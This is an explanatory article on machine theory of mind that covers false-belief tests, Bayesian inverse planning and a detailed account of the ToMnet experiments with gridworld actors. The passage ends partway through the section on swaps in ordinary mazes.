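# Meta-learned theory of mind in artificial agents and the assumptions behind it

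## Theory of mind, false beliefs and learning to learn

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict what they do. Psychologists study it in children, adults and other animals, and computer scientists have tried to reproduce it in machines. In one approach, researchers train a neural network on the behaviour of many artificial agents so that it can predict what a new agent will do after watching it only briefly. The best-known example is ToMnet, which DeepMind published in 2018. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that researchers tried to build machine theory of mind without first defining it formally, so each group solved only part of the problem.

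The psychological idea goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees impute mental states to themselves and others. They called this system of inferences a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, with all three errors on a single problem. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the person was trying to do, but conceded that this experiment alone could not rule out simpler explanations, such as Sarah completing a familiar sequence of events.

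### The Sally-Anne test

A belief is easiest to detect when it is wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used this fact to design a puppet play in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used the play to test autistic children. In the version that became standard, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the watching child where Sally will look for it.

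The right answer is the basket. Anne has to move the marble because otherwise a child could pass by naming its actual location, without thinking about Sally. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two further questions that check whether the child has followed the story, asking where the marble is now and where it was at the start. According to the same review, children begin to grasp false beliefs at about three or four, and the ability becomes stable only at five or six.

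Leslie (2000) points out that predicting where Sally will search requires both her desire for the marble, which explains why she searches, and her belief about its location, which explains where she looks. Researchers still dispute whether passing the false-belief test shows a theory of mind or only a set of generalisations about behaviour, as *Chimpanzee minds* suggests for apes.

### A corridor of nine squares

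Machine versions of the test often use a gridworld, a maze of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. A single corridor is enough to show the parts of the test.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue block | | agent | | star | | | | red block |

The agent must touch the star and then reach the block it prefers. It can step left, step right or stay where it is, and it loses one point for each of these actions until it reaches that block. It sees two squares in either direction and knows that one block stands at each end.

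The actor is the agent that moves, and the observer is the system that watches the actor and tries to predict its behavior. A reward is the number of points an action earns, here minus one per move. The actor's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities such as 67% left, 24% stay and 9% right.

The usual mathematical description of such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of acting in a world whose full state the agent cannot see. It consists of:

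- a set of states (in the corridor, where the actor and the blocks are, and whether the actor has touched the star);
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone;
- a reward for each state and action;
- a discount factor, at most 1, by which later rewards count for less;
- an observation function, which fixes what the actor sees in each state.

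The actor cannot see everything, so it has to act on a belief, which *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines in the standard way as a probability distribution over states. With full observability, the actor sees the complete state of the world and needs no such distribution, and the model reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP).

Sally's mistake is easy to reproduce here. From square 3, the actor sees the blue block in square 1. It walks to the star in square 5, and the two blocks swap places as it arrives. It now sees only squares 3 to 7, so it misses the swap. If it prefers blue, it will turn left, towards the red block. An actor that could see four squares each way would notice the swap and turn right.

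Two actors in the same corridor can differ in what they see as well as in what they want. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022) describes an actor's type by its perception, preferences and strategy. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), the ToMnet paper, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues use notation that assigns the rewards, discount factor and observation function to the actor, and only states, actions and transitions to the world, so the same maze can be used with any number of different actors.

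### Running a planner backwards

The older approach to predicting an actor starts from a planner, a procedure that works out good moves for a given goal. The observer runs it in reverse and asks which goals would make the observed moves sensible. This is Bayesian inverse planning. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum state it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

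The last factor is the prior, the probability of each goal before the actor moves. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with that goal would act as this one did. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior.

In the corridor without a swap, an actor that sees all nine squares stands on the star, and the observer wants to know which block it is after. Most earlier actors preferred red, so the prior is 0.3 for blue and 0.7 for red. The likelihood is calculated by counting moves. If the goal is blue, the total cost of the route is 4 points if the actor first steps left, 5 if it first stays put and 6 if it first steps right. Baker and colleagues assume that actors usually but not always take the lowest-cost option, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a higher β means fewer lapses. With β = 1,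 this gives the policy quoted above, 0.67 for left, 0.24 for staying and 0.09 for right. For an actor after the red block, the probabilities for left and right are reversed.

The actor steps left.

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of a step left | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| Posterior | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The first step left reverses the prior, making blue the more likely option, and a second would raise the probability of blue to 0.96. Weighting the two policies by their posterior probabilities, 0.76 and 0.24, gives a probability of 0.53 that the next move is also to the left. Before the first step, weighting them by the prior gave a probability of 0.26 for a move to the left.

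The calculation assumed that the actor knew where the blocks were. Suppose the blocks have just swapped places, but an actor with the shorter sight did not see this and steps left. An observer that assumes the actor sees everything assigns a probability of 0.95 to the actor wanting the red block, because that block is now on the left. An observer that accounts for what the actor could see still assigns 0.76 to blue, so the assumption about the actor's sight changes which goal the observer infers.

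In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption by replacing the MDP with a POMDP and inferring beliefs and desires together. In their main example, a student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and wrongly expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Across 73 such scenarios, the model's output correlated with average human judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that gave the actor full observability, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A simple rule based on the direction of movement did nearly as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much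 worse on desires (0.62), so a good score on beliefs alone is weak evidence for the full model.

All this works from very little data because the designers specify so much in advance: the possible goals, the costs, the effect of every action, how far the actor can see, how it updates its beliefs and how often it errs. They also choose the prior over goals. The 2009 study compared three versions, in which the actor keeps a single goal, may change its goal, or may have subgoals on the way. The second fitted people's running judgements best in the first experiment. Inference can also take a lot of computation, because the observer has to plan on behalf of every hypothetical actor. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed for exact inference is proportional to the number of possible goals, even for actors that plan only a little at each step.

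Recent work has reduced the amount of modeling done by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a program to propose and adjust the model of the actor, and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* approximates the actor's policy with likelihoods from a language model. Both still explicitly invert a model of how mental states lead to actions.

### Learning the inference from many actors

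Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training across many tasks so that a new one can be learned from little data. Here each task is a new actor. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the general training loop, which in the corridor runs as follows:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw an actor at random from the training population, the set of actors on which the observer is trained.
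3. Let the actor behave, and have the network predict each action before it happens.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly so as to reduce its prediction error, and start again with another actor.

The error in the last step is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the actor took. If the actor steps left, the loss is 2.4 if the network gave that step a probability of 0.09, and 0.4 if it gave it 0.67. The network has no label for the actor it faces. Genewein and colleagues show that its expected loss is then lowest if it predicts with a mixture of all the actors' policies, each weighted by its posterior probability given the behaviour so far. If 30% of the training population prefers blue and every actor follows the rule with β = 1, that mixture gives a step left a probability of 0.26 at first and 0.53 after one step left, the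 same as the inverse planner. A well-trained network would reach these probabilities without being given a list of goals, a table of costs or Bayes' rule.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the network's internal activity changes as it processes a new actor's behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore treat the trained weights as a prior over actors, and the vector the network computes from one actor's behaviour as the posterior for that actor. Unlike the entries in the inverse planner's table, the numbers in this vector are not labelled with goals.

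The equivalence with Bayes holds only if the network is expressive enough and training converges. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), no known theorem guarantees this, though in practice such networks often come close. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the equivalence on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

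ToMnet relies on data instead of hand-design, and it needs a lot of data. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned that way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

The learned prior also covers only the training population. Genewein and colleagues distinguish a new instance of a familiar kind from a task that calls for behaviour unlike anything in training. A predictor can handle a coin whose bias never came up in training if the training coins covered the whole range of biases. On a task of the second kind, even an ideal predictor may never reach the right answer, whatever it observes, because the right hypothesis had zero prior probability. In the corridor, a network that has met only block-seekers should cope with a new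 block-seeker, but perhaps not with an actor that paces up and down and wants neither block.

### The actor's view and the observer's view

In a POMDP, "partially observable" refers to how much of the state the actor can observe. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines the full range of observability for the acting agent, from one that always knows the exact state to one that receives no information about it. Rabinowitz and colleagues specify what the observer sees separately, with its own observation function.

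In the Sally-Anne test, the child sees everything and Sally does not. The equivalent in the corridor is an observer that sees all nine squares while the actor sees five. This observer sees the swap and only has to work out whether the actor could have seen it too.

The actor may instead see the whole corridor while the observer sees only squares 3 to 7. If the observer has learned that this actor prefers blue, it can infer from a step left that the blue block is probably at the left end. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) studies this kind of arrangement, with an actor that also chooses its moves to influence what the observer infers.

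People are good at inferring facts about the world from someone else's behaviour. In a second experiment by Baker and colleagues in 2017, participants had to work out the locations of three food carts they could not see from the path of a customer, who could see only what was in his line of sight. The inverse-planning model's answers correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version that assumed the customer was fully informed.

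When the observer and the actor each see only part of the state, the observer has to infer the actor's goal, the actor's belief and the state of the world together. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) keeps the number of candidate beliefs finite by dividing the actor's initial belief into a few equal portions of probability and trying every way of spreading them over the possible states. Ten states and three portions give 220 candidate beliefs, and the observer must combine each one with every goal and every starting state. A system that succeeds when it sees the complete state may well fail here, since it can no longer compare the true state with what the actor could see.

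### Four questions for every system

Published results in this field are hard to compare unless the answers to four questions stand next to the score.

1. What does the observer see? It may have the complete state of the world, or a partial view of its own.
2. What labels do its designers train it on? Anyone who watches an actor can record its actions. A belief label, a record of what the actor believes, requires some access to the actor's inner workings or a substitute for it.
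3. How do the test actors differ from the training actors? They may be new individuals of a familiar kind, or they may see, want or plan in ways that no training actor did.
4. Does the observer take part in the task? An observer that only watches can be wrong at no cost to itself and without affecting the actor. Once it acts in the same world, its errors affect its own results, and its moves change the behaviour it is trying to predict.

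## ToMnet, a network trained to predict unfamiliar agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. They tested it on three populations: actors that moved at random, actors that planned the best route to a favourite object, and neural networks that had learned to navigate by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

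### An observer with an unrestricted view

Each maze is an 11 by 11 grid with a few random walls and four coloured objects. An actor can step up, down, left or right, or stay still. Walking onto an object consumes it and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 31 steps, or 51 for the deep reinforcement learning actors.

Since rewards and observation functions belong to the actors, the designers could sample actors and mazes independently. The observer therefore cannot rely on memorising routes, because what it learns about an actor in one maze has to be useful in another, where the walls and objects are in different places.

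In state s, actor i sees ω_i(s), where ω_i is its own observation function. The observer has two functions of its own, one for the state and one for the actor's action a. In every experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues set both to the identity:

ω_obs(s) = s and α_obs(a) = a

ToMnet thus receives every wall, object and action exactly as it is. It does not receive the actor's rewards, policy or name, or any mark on the grid showing how far the actor can see. The notation also allows for an observer with a partial or noisy view, but the paper leaves that case to future work.

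In each training example, the observer gets some past episodes of one actor, each in a different maze, and sometimes the start of a current episode in a new maze. It must then predict the rest of the current episode. The actor's internal state does not carry over between episodes, so the past episodes can reveal only lasting traits.

ToMnet's task resembles imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy a demonstrator. But imitation learning requires the system to carry out the behaviour itself, and usually assumes that the demonstrator is worth copying. ToMnet only predicts what the actor will do, and the actor may have less information about the maze than ToMnet has, so predicting accurately sometimes means predicting a mistake.

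### Character, mental state and prediction

ToMnet consists of three neural networks, which the designers train together. The character net turns each past episode into a short vector and adds these vectors up to give the character embedding c, a summary of the actor's lasting traits. The mental-state net turns the current episode so far into the mental-state embedding m. The prediction net combines both with the current state of the maze:

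c = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode N)

m = g(current episode so far, c)

prediction = h(current state, c, m)

In the corridor example from the previous section, c might record that the actor has chosen blue each time, and m that it saw the blue block on the left before it walked to the star. The design does not enforce this division. The names describe which episodes each network receives, and training determines what the vectors contain.

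The sum parallels the way evidence combines under Bayes' rule. If an actor's episodes are independent once its traits are fixed, their likelihoods multiply, so their log-likelihoods add. An observer can then evaluate each episode separately and add up the evidence, in any order and for any number of episodes. With no past episodes, the sum is zero, and ToMnet has to rely on what is typical of the training population.

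For the deep reinforcement learning actors, c is eight numbers and m is a stack of 32 maps of the whole maze. The mental-state net can therefore represent information by location, while the character net must summarize an actor in eight numbers that aren't tied to any particular maze.

In the random-actor experiment ToMnet predicts only the next action. For the other two populations it makes three kinds of prediction, each with its own loss:

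- **The next action.** The loss is the log loss, as in the corridor example.
- **The objects consumed.** For each object ToMnet gives a probability that the actor will consume it by the end of the episode. The loss is again the log loss, summed over the objects.
- **The successor representation.** This is the discounted frequency with which the actor will visit each square from now on. The loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual frequencies, −Σ SR(s) log ŜR(s), where SR(s) is the actual frequency for square s and ŜR(s) the predicted one.

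To illustrate the successor representation, suppose that the actor in the corridor stands on the star in square 5 and walks left to the blue block in square 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the five squares on its path get weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.52, 0.26, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03, which mostly describe where the actor is about to be. With a discount factor of 0.99, each square gets about 0.20, so the weights cover the whole route almost evenly. ToMnet predicts the representation for discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so it has to get both the next few steps and the destination right.

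An observer could record all three targets. Only the last experiment added an output for the actor's beliefs. The losses had equal weight, and ToMnet trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples, except for the random actors. Mao and colleagues quote the resulting total of 32 million examples in their comparison with infants.

### Random actors and the Dirichlet prior

The random actors have no goals and ignore the maze. Each chooses every move using five fixed probabilities, one per action. ToMnet sees zero to ten single moves by an actor and has to predict its next one. The designers left out the mental-state net because the actors have no changing state to track.

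They drew the five probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. In its symmetric form it has a single setting, the concentration α, and gives a set of probabilities p₁ to p₅ a density proportional to

p₁^(α−1) × p₂^(α−1) × p₃^(α−1) × p₄^(α−1) × p₅^(α−1)

When α is small, each actor tends to favour one move. At α = 0.01, one actor might almost always go left and another almost always go up. At α = 3, most actors spread their moves fairly evenly. Rabinowitz and colleagues call actors with the same α a species. They trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 actors from each species.

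The exact Bayesian answer is easy to derive here. If the actor steps left, the likelihood of that step is the actor's own probability of going left. Multiplying the prior by it raises the exponent for "left" by one and leaves the others alone, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution. After n moves, of which k were to the left, the probability that the next one is to the left is

(k + α) / (n + 5α)

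The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen each action α times. Before the first move, the formula gives each action a probability of 1/5, whatever the value of α. After one step left, the probability of another step left is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α).

| Moves seen, all to the left | α = 0.01 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The same observation should make the prediction nearly certain for one species and hardly change it for the other. ToMnet learned this difference from examples alone. Its predictions closely match the exact answers in a plot by Rabinowitz and colleagues, who did not quantify the remaining error. They did not find the match surprising, given the general results on meta-learning and Bayesian inference.

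Mikulik and colleagues trained networks that matched the exact answer on a closely related task, with three outcomes instead of five and α = 1. In the examples they show, a network trained on 20 observations still matched the exact answer over 30.

A wrong learned prior can make predictions much worse than having no prior. For example, if an ideal observer for α = 0.01 sees an actor from the α = 3 species step left once, it gives another step left a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four actions about 0.01. On average, though, these actors do something else three times out of four. The observer's expected log loss is 3.50, compared with 1.60 for an observer with the right prior and 1.61 for one that gives every action a probability of 0.2. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet across species, it also predicted new actors best when they came from the species it had trained on.

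They also trained one ToMnet on both species together, which makes the inference hierarchical, because the observer has to work out both the species and the individual. Suppose half the actors come from each species. A first step left doesn't help identify the species, since both take any given first step with probability 0.2. The chance of a second step left is then the average of 0.96 and 0.25, about 0.61. If the actor does step left again, the probability that it belongs to the lopsided species rises from 0.50 to 0.79. Any other action would lower it to 0.05 instead. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet learned to make this kind of inference too.

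The exact answer depends only on how often the actor has chosen each action. When the designers limited the character embedding to two numbers so that they could plot it, each actor's direction from the centre depended on its most frequent action, and its distance increased with how often it had chosen that action. The embedding was therefore roughly a tally of actions. A tally is enough to predict a random actor and has little to do with theory of mind, but the result confirms that the learning procedure works where the right answer is known.

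### What one past route gives away

The actors in the next experiment see the whole maze and pursue rewards in it. The rewards for the four objects again come from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so nearly all the reward falls on one object. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and walking into a wall carries a penalty of 0.05. The actors plan by value iteration, a procedure that starts with a rough guess at the value of each square and repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next square. Once the values stop changing, the actor chooses the best action in each square, picking at random if several are equally good.

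After seeing one complete past episode from an actor, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that qualitatively matched what the actor did. In a harder version of the task, it saw only single moves, one from each of up to ten past mazes. One move is weak evidence, because a step to the right may lead towards two or three objects at once. Accuracy rose with the number of moves. Even with no past moves, ToMnet did better than chance, because all these actors share some behaviour. They move out of corners, for example, and an actor walled in with a single object will consume it whatever it prefers, because this ends the episode and stops the penalties.

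On this task, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet performed comparably to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of inverse planning that infers an actor's rewards from its moves by assuming that it plans well. They expect ToMnet to need more data than this method when actors are nearly rational planners, because it has to learn that they plan well, which the other method assumes. But ToMnet can also be trained on actors that do not plan at all. They left open whether ToMnet would perform as well as the other method on harder problems.

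In a third version, 20% of the actors had a penalty of 0.5 per move instead of 0.01. For an ordinary actor, a favourite object worth 1 and ten squares away gives a net reward of 0.90, while a worthless object two squares away gives −0.02. For an actor with the higher penalty, the same two objects give −4 and −1, so it heads for the nearer one. Actors with the same preferences may therefore behave quite differently.

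One past route can be very informative or rather ambiguous. If the actor walked past nearer objects to reach a distant orange one, it must want orange and face only a small penalty for moving. After seeing such a route, ToMnet predicted that the actor would head for the orange object from anywhere in a new maze.

Suppose that the actor took the nearest object instead, a green one. A high-cost actor would nearly always do this. An ordinary actor does it only if its favourite happens to be the nearest, about one time in four. The posterior probability of high costs is then

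(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

The short route has raised the probability that the actor prefers green from 0.2 to 0.5. In a new maze where green is far away, the actor is therefore about equally likely to go for green or the closest object. ToMnet predicted green less confidently after a short route and generally predicted that the actor would take a nearby object.

ToMnet doesn't have to output an actor's rewards, but in this simple task its embeddings reflected them. When each actor's embedding was two numbers, plotted as a point, the points formed groups by favourite object, even if the designers had trained ToMnet to predict only the next action.

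### Three species of trained network

For the last population, the designers trained the actors as well as the observer. They added a fifth object to the maze, a subgoal that does not end the episode when reached, as consuming any of the other four does. An actor gets 1 point for reaching the subgoal, 1 for consuming its preferred object, and nothing for the other three. It therefore does best if it visits the subgoal first and then goes to its preferred object, avoiding the other three throughout.

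The actors came in three species:

- Blind actors receive only their own previous action and reward, which they can remember.
- Sighted actors without memory see a window of 5 by 5 squares around them and react to that alone.
- Sighted actors with memory see the same window and can also remember what they saw earlier.

ToMnet received four past episodes of an actor and the start of a current episode, cut off at a random point. Its input did not include the actor's species, but its maps of where the actor would go next differed by species in sensible ways. It predicted that blind actors would walk until they hit a wall and then turn, that memoryless actors would take whatever object they came across, and that actors with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

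To find out what each embedding contributed, Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained versions of ToMnet without the character net, without the mental-state net and without either. They then took the trained networks and shuffled the embeddings, so that ToMnet had to predict one actor from the embedding of another. These are the losses on test actors, where lower is better:

| Embeddings | Next action | Objects consumed | Successor representation |
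|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, mental state shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

An observer that assigned each of the five actions a probability of 0.2 would have an action loss of 1.61. Using information about the maze and the population's general habits lowers the loss to 1.12, and adding the two embeddings lowers it to 0.73. With the embeddings, the geometric mean of the probability ToMnet assigns to the actor's true next action rises from 0.33 to 0.48. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because the actors' policies are partly random, but the paper does not report how much.

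The character embedding matters most for predicting which objects the actor will consume. Alone, it reduces the loss from 0.36 to 0.16, and adding the mental-state embedding reduces it by only another 0.02. This makes sense because an actor's object preference is a lasting trait. For predicting the next action, each embedding helps even when the other is present.

The shuffled results show that the extra networks did not help merely by making ToMnet larger. When ToMnet is given another actor's character embedding, its action loss rises to 1.69, which is worse than uniform guessing, so it evidently relies on what the embedding contains.

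The table is weaker evidence that the mental-state embedding represents anything mental. The opening of an episode also shows what kind of actor is involved, and a network without the character net can use it to work that out. Memoryless actors have no internal state to infer. To show that ToMnet tracks what an actor has seen, the designers needed situations in which the actor's information is out of date, which they built for their false-belief experiments.

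### How a bottleneck revealed the wall-followers

When the agents ToMnet observed were trained networks, its character embedding was no longer interpretable. ToMnet did not train well with a two-dimensional embedding, and the designers could find no structure in an eight-dimensional one. They then added a variational information bottleneck, which penalizes the information in the embedding.

The character net now produces a bell curve for each of the eight numbers, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the prediction net receives a random draw from it. The training loss gains a penalty for every curve that differs from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each number the penalty is

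β × ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the designers raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01. (They applied the same kind of penalty to the mental-state embedding.) A number that carries no information can stay at μ = 0 and σ = 1 and costs nothing. One that places an actor precisely, say at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, costs 0.04, and is only worth having if it lowers the prediction losses by more than that.

Under this pressure, four of the eight numbers went unused. Two separated the three species, and two separated the four preferred objects. For blind actors, the preference numbers stayed at their default, as they should, because an actor that cannot see the objects cannot show which one it prefers.

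The sighted actors without memory fell into two groups, which the designers had not expected. To find out how the groups differed, they took the embedding at the centre of each and had ToMnet predict how an actor with that embedding would move in various mazes. One group explored anticlockwise and the other clockwise. These are the right-hand and left-hand rules, the classic ways of getting around a maze without memory by always keeping one hand on the wall. Which rule an actor followed depended on its training run.

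The result is attractive because the labels did not identify which actors were wall-followers. The sample was small, though, with only ten separately trained networks of this species in the test set. ToMnet also separated the two groups without describing the rule, and the researchers had to work out what the difference was.

They could also check the other axes only because they knew each actor's species and preference and could colour the points accordingly. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) write that embeddings of this kind are opaque and may not correspond to particular mental states, so nobody can change what the actor wants or believes in the embedding and see how the prediction changes. Their own system has separate, editable outputs for beliefs and desires, but it needs the true beliefs and desires as training labels.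 The bottleneck made ToMnet's embedding easier to read without such labels, but did not determine in advance what each number would represent.

### How unfamiliar the test actors were

The deep reinforcement learning experiment used 120 actors to train ToMnet and another 120 to test it. For each of three species of actor, the designers trained networks from 33 random seeds, which set the initial weights and the course of training. They kept the 20 networks with the highest average reward and randomly assigned ten to the training group and ten to the test group. Each group therefore had 30 networks, and each network served as four actors.

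The fourfold increase comes from rearranging the actors' input channels. An actor receives each type of object on a separate channel, so a network that prefers blue objects will seek pink ones if its blue and pink channels are swapped. This produced an actor for each of the four preferences without further training, but it also means that the 120 test actors come from 30 independent networks. The four versions of a blind actor presumably behave alike, because it has no object channels to swap.

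A test actor was unfamiliar in that ToMnet had never seen that particular network. ToMnet had already seen the same species, the same four preferences and the same kind of maze, and the same algorithm had trained all the actors for the same task. The designers had also removed the least successful networks, which might have been the oddest.

| Population | New in the test actors | Same as in training |
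|---|---|---|
| Random | Action probabilities | Species, except in the swapped-species test |
| Goal-seeking | Exact rewards | Planner, costs, and nearly always one clear favourite among four objects |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Random seed | Species, preferences, task and training algorithm |

The goal-seeking actors were even less novel. Nearly all the reward goes to one object, so there are in effect four types of actor, or eight counting the high-cost ones, and ToMnet was trained on all of them.

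The losses fit this reading. With both embeddings, ToMnet's action loss was 0.72 on new episodes of the training actors and 0.73 on the test actors. Its losses on the other two predictions were slightly lower for the test actors than for the training actors (0.14 against 0.16 for objects consumed, 2.04 against 2.16 for the successor representation). ToMnet had clearly not just memorised individuals, but a new seed also seems to have made an actor barely harder to predict. The version with only a mental-state embedding was an exception, with an action loss of 0.83 on training actors and 0.98 on test actors.

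Genewein and colleagues distinguish new instances of a familiar kind from substantially new tasks, and note that the two are hard to tell apart for large language models because no one knows exactly what distribution their training data came from. For ToMnet the distinction is easy, because its designers wrote the programs that produced the actors. Nearly all of their tests use new instances of a familiar kind, including those that swap the species of random actors. A prior with α = 0.01 makes actors that spread their actions evenly improbable but not impossible, and it counts for only 0.05 imaginary observations in total, so an ideal observer that keeps watching soon predicts from the actor's real habits. The observer would not adapt this way to an actor whose way of behaving the prior excludes, and in later tests ToMnet-style observers did poorly on kinds of scene that were missing from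 training.

Later comparisons do not always test ToMnet on held-out actors. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) retrained ToMnet as a baseline for predicting where simulated pedestrians are going on a campus map with 3,185 points. They used the Brier score, the sum of squared errors over all possible destinations, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and close to 1 for one spread evenly over the map. ToMnet's score improved from 0.86 after a quarter of the path to 0.72 near the end. A Bayesian inverse planner started worse than ToMnet, at 0.96, but finished better, at 0.42. Their own model scored 0.10 throughout. This is odd because, by their own account, a path may still fit many destinations after a quarter of the way, so predictions should improve near the end.

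All 100 pedestrians appear in both the training and the test data, each contributing 700 walks for training and 300 for testing. A model can therefore do well by learning the habits of this population, whereas ToMnet was designed to predict actors absent from its training data. The comparison still suggests that ToMnet's success in small mazes does not carry over easily to a large map, even when the actors are familiar.

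## A false-belief test with an observer that sees everything

An actor develops a false belief when the world changes and it does not notice. To produce such cases, Rabinowitz and colleagues reused the maze with the subgoal, here marked by a star. Whenever the actor steps on the star, there is a 0.1 probability that the other four objects instantly swap places at random. The actor sees only 5 by 5 squares, so it may miss the swap.

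All the actors in this experiment could see and had memory. ToMnet was trained on 40 of them and tested on another 40. Since the designers again gave each trained network four different preferences, each group contained only ten independent networks. As before, ToMnet received four past episodes of each actor and part of the current one, this time up to the swap.

### One episode, square by square

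Suppose one row of the maze has a blue object in column 3, the star in column 8 and a pink object in column 11. The other two objects are far away in other rows. The actor prefers blue, starts in column 4 and can see two columns to either side.

| Actor's column | Columns in view | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2–6 | The actor sees the blue object in column 3 |
| 5 | 3–7 | The blue object is still in view |
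| 6 | 4–8 | The blue object drops out of view and the star appears |
| 7 | 5–9 | Nothing changes |
| 8 | 6–10 | The actor reaches the star, and blue and pink trade places |
| 7 | 5–9 | The actor heads back towards column 3 |
| 6 | 4–8 | Nothing changes |
| 5 | 3–7 | The actor sees the pink object in column 3 |

After the swap, the actor takes three steps to the left, although the blue object is now three squares to the right of the star. This is reasonable because the view from the star is the same whether or not a swap has just happened. Swaps are rare, and if all arrangements are equally likely, one swap in four leaves the blue object where it was. An ideal actor on the star would therefore give column 3 a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925 in both cases.

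ToMnet's input includes all eleven columns throughout, including during the swap. If it based its prediction on the blue object's true position, it would predict that the actor steps right. To predict a step to the left, it has to take into account that the actor could not see columns 3 and 11. If the star had been in column 5, the actor would have seen the blue object disappear from column 3, and ToMnet should no longer predict a step to the left.

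### The hand-built Sally-Anne test

ToMnet had no output for beliefs at this stage, so Rabinowitz and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants and apes, who have trouble reporting what someone else believes. In those studies, researchers record where the subjects look in anticipation, or whether they seem surprised by what someone does. The equivalent for ToMnet is its prediction of the actor's next move.

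The designers built scenes like the one above and forced the actors along the path to the star. By making the path longer or shorter, they controlled whether the actor could still see the blue object's original square when the swap happened. They then measured how much a swap reduced the probability of a step back to the left:

Δπ = (π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)) / π(left | no swap) × 100%

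For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the reduction is 75%. The researchers calculated the reduction once from the actors' real policies and once from ToMnet's predictions.

A swap made the actors much less likely to turn back when the original square was at most two squares away, but made no difference when it was further away. ToMnet predicted this pattern.

For the actors, the second half of the result follows from the design. An actor that misses the swap receives the same input as if nothing had happened, so its next move has the same probabilities. ToMnet's input does change, because its map shows the objects in their new places, so it had to learn to keep its predictions the same when the actor misses the swap.

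The test covers only one kind of scene, on a path that the actors did not choose. The measure also leaves out where else an actor might go, so an observer could correctly predict that an actor won't turn left and still be wrong about what it will do instead.

### Swaps in ordinary mazes

To check the result more broadly, Rabinowitz and colleagues let the test actors move freely through randomly generated mazes until they reached the star. They kept only the episodes in which the actor had seen its preferred object on the way. For each episode, they compared a continuation with a swap to one without.

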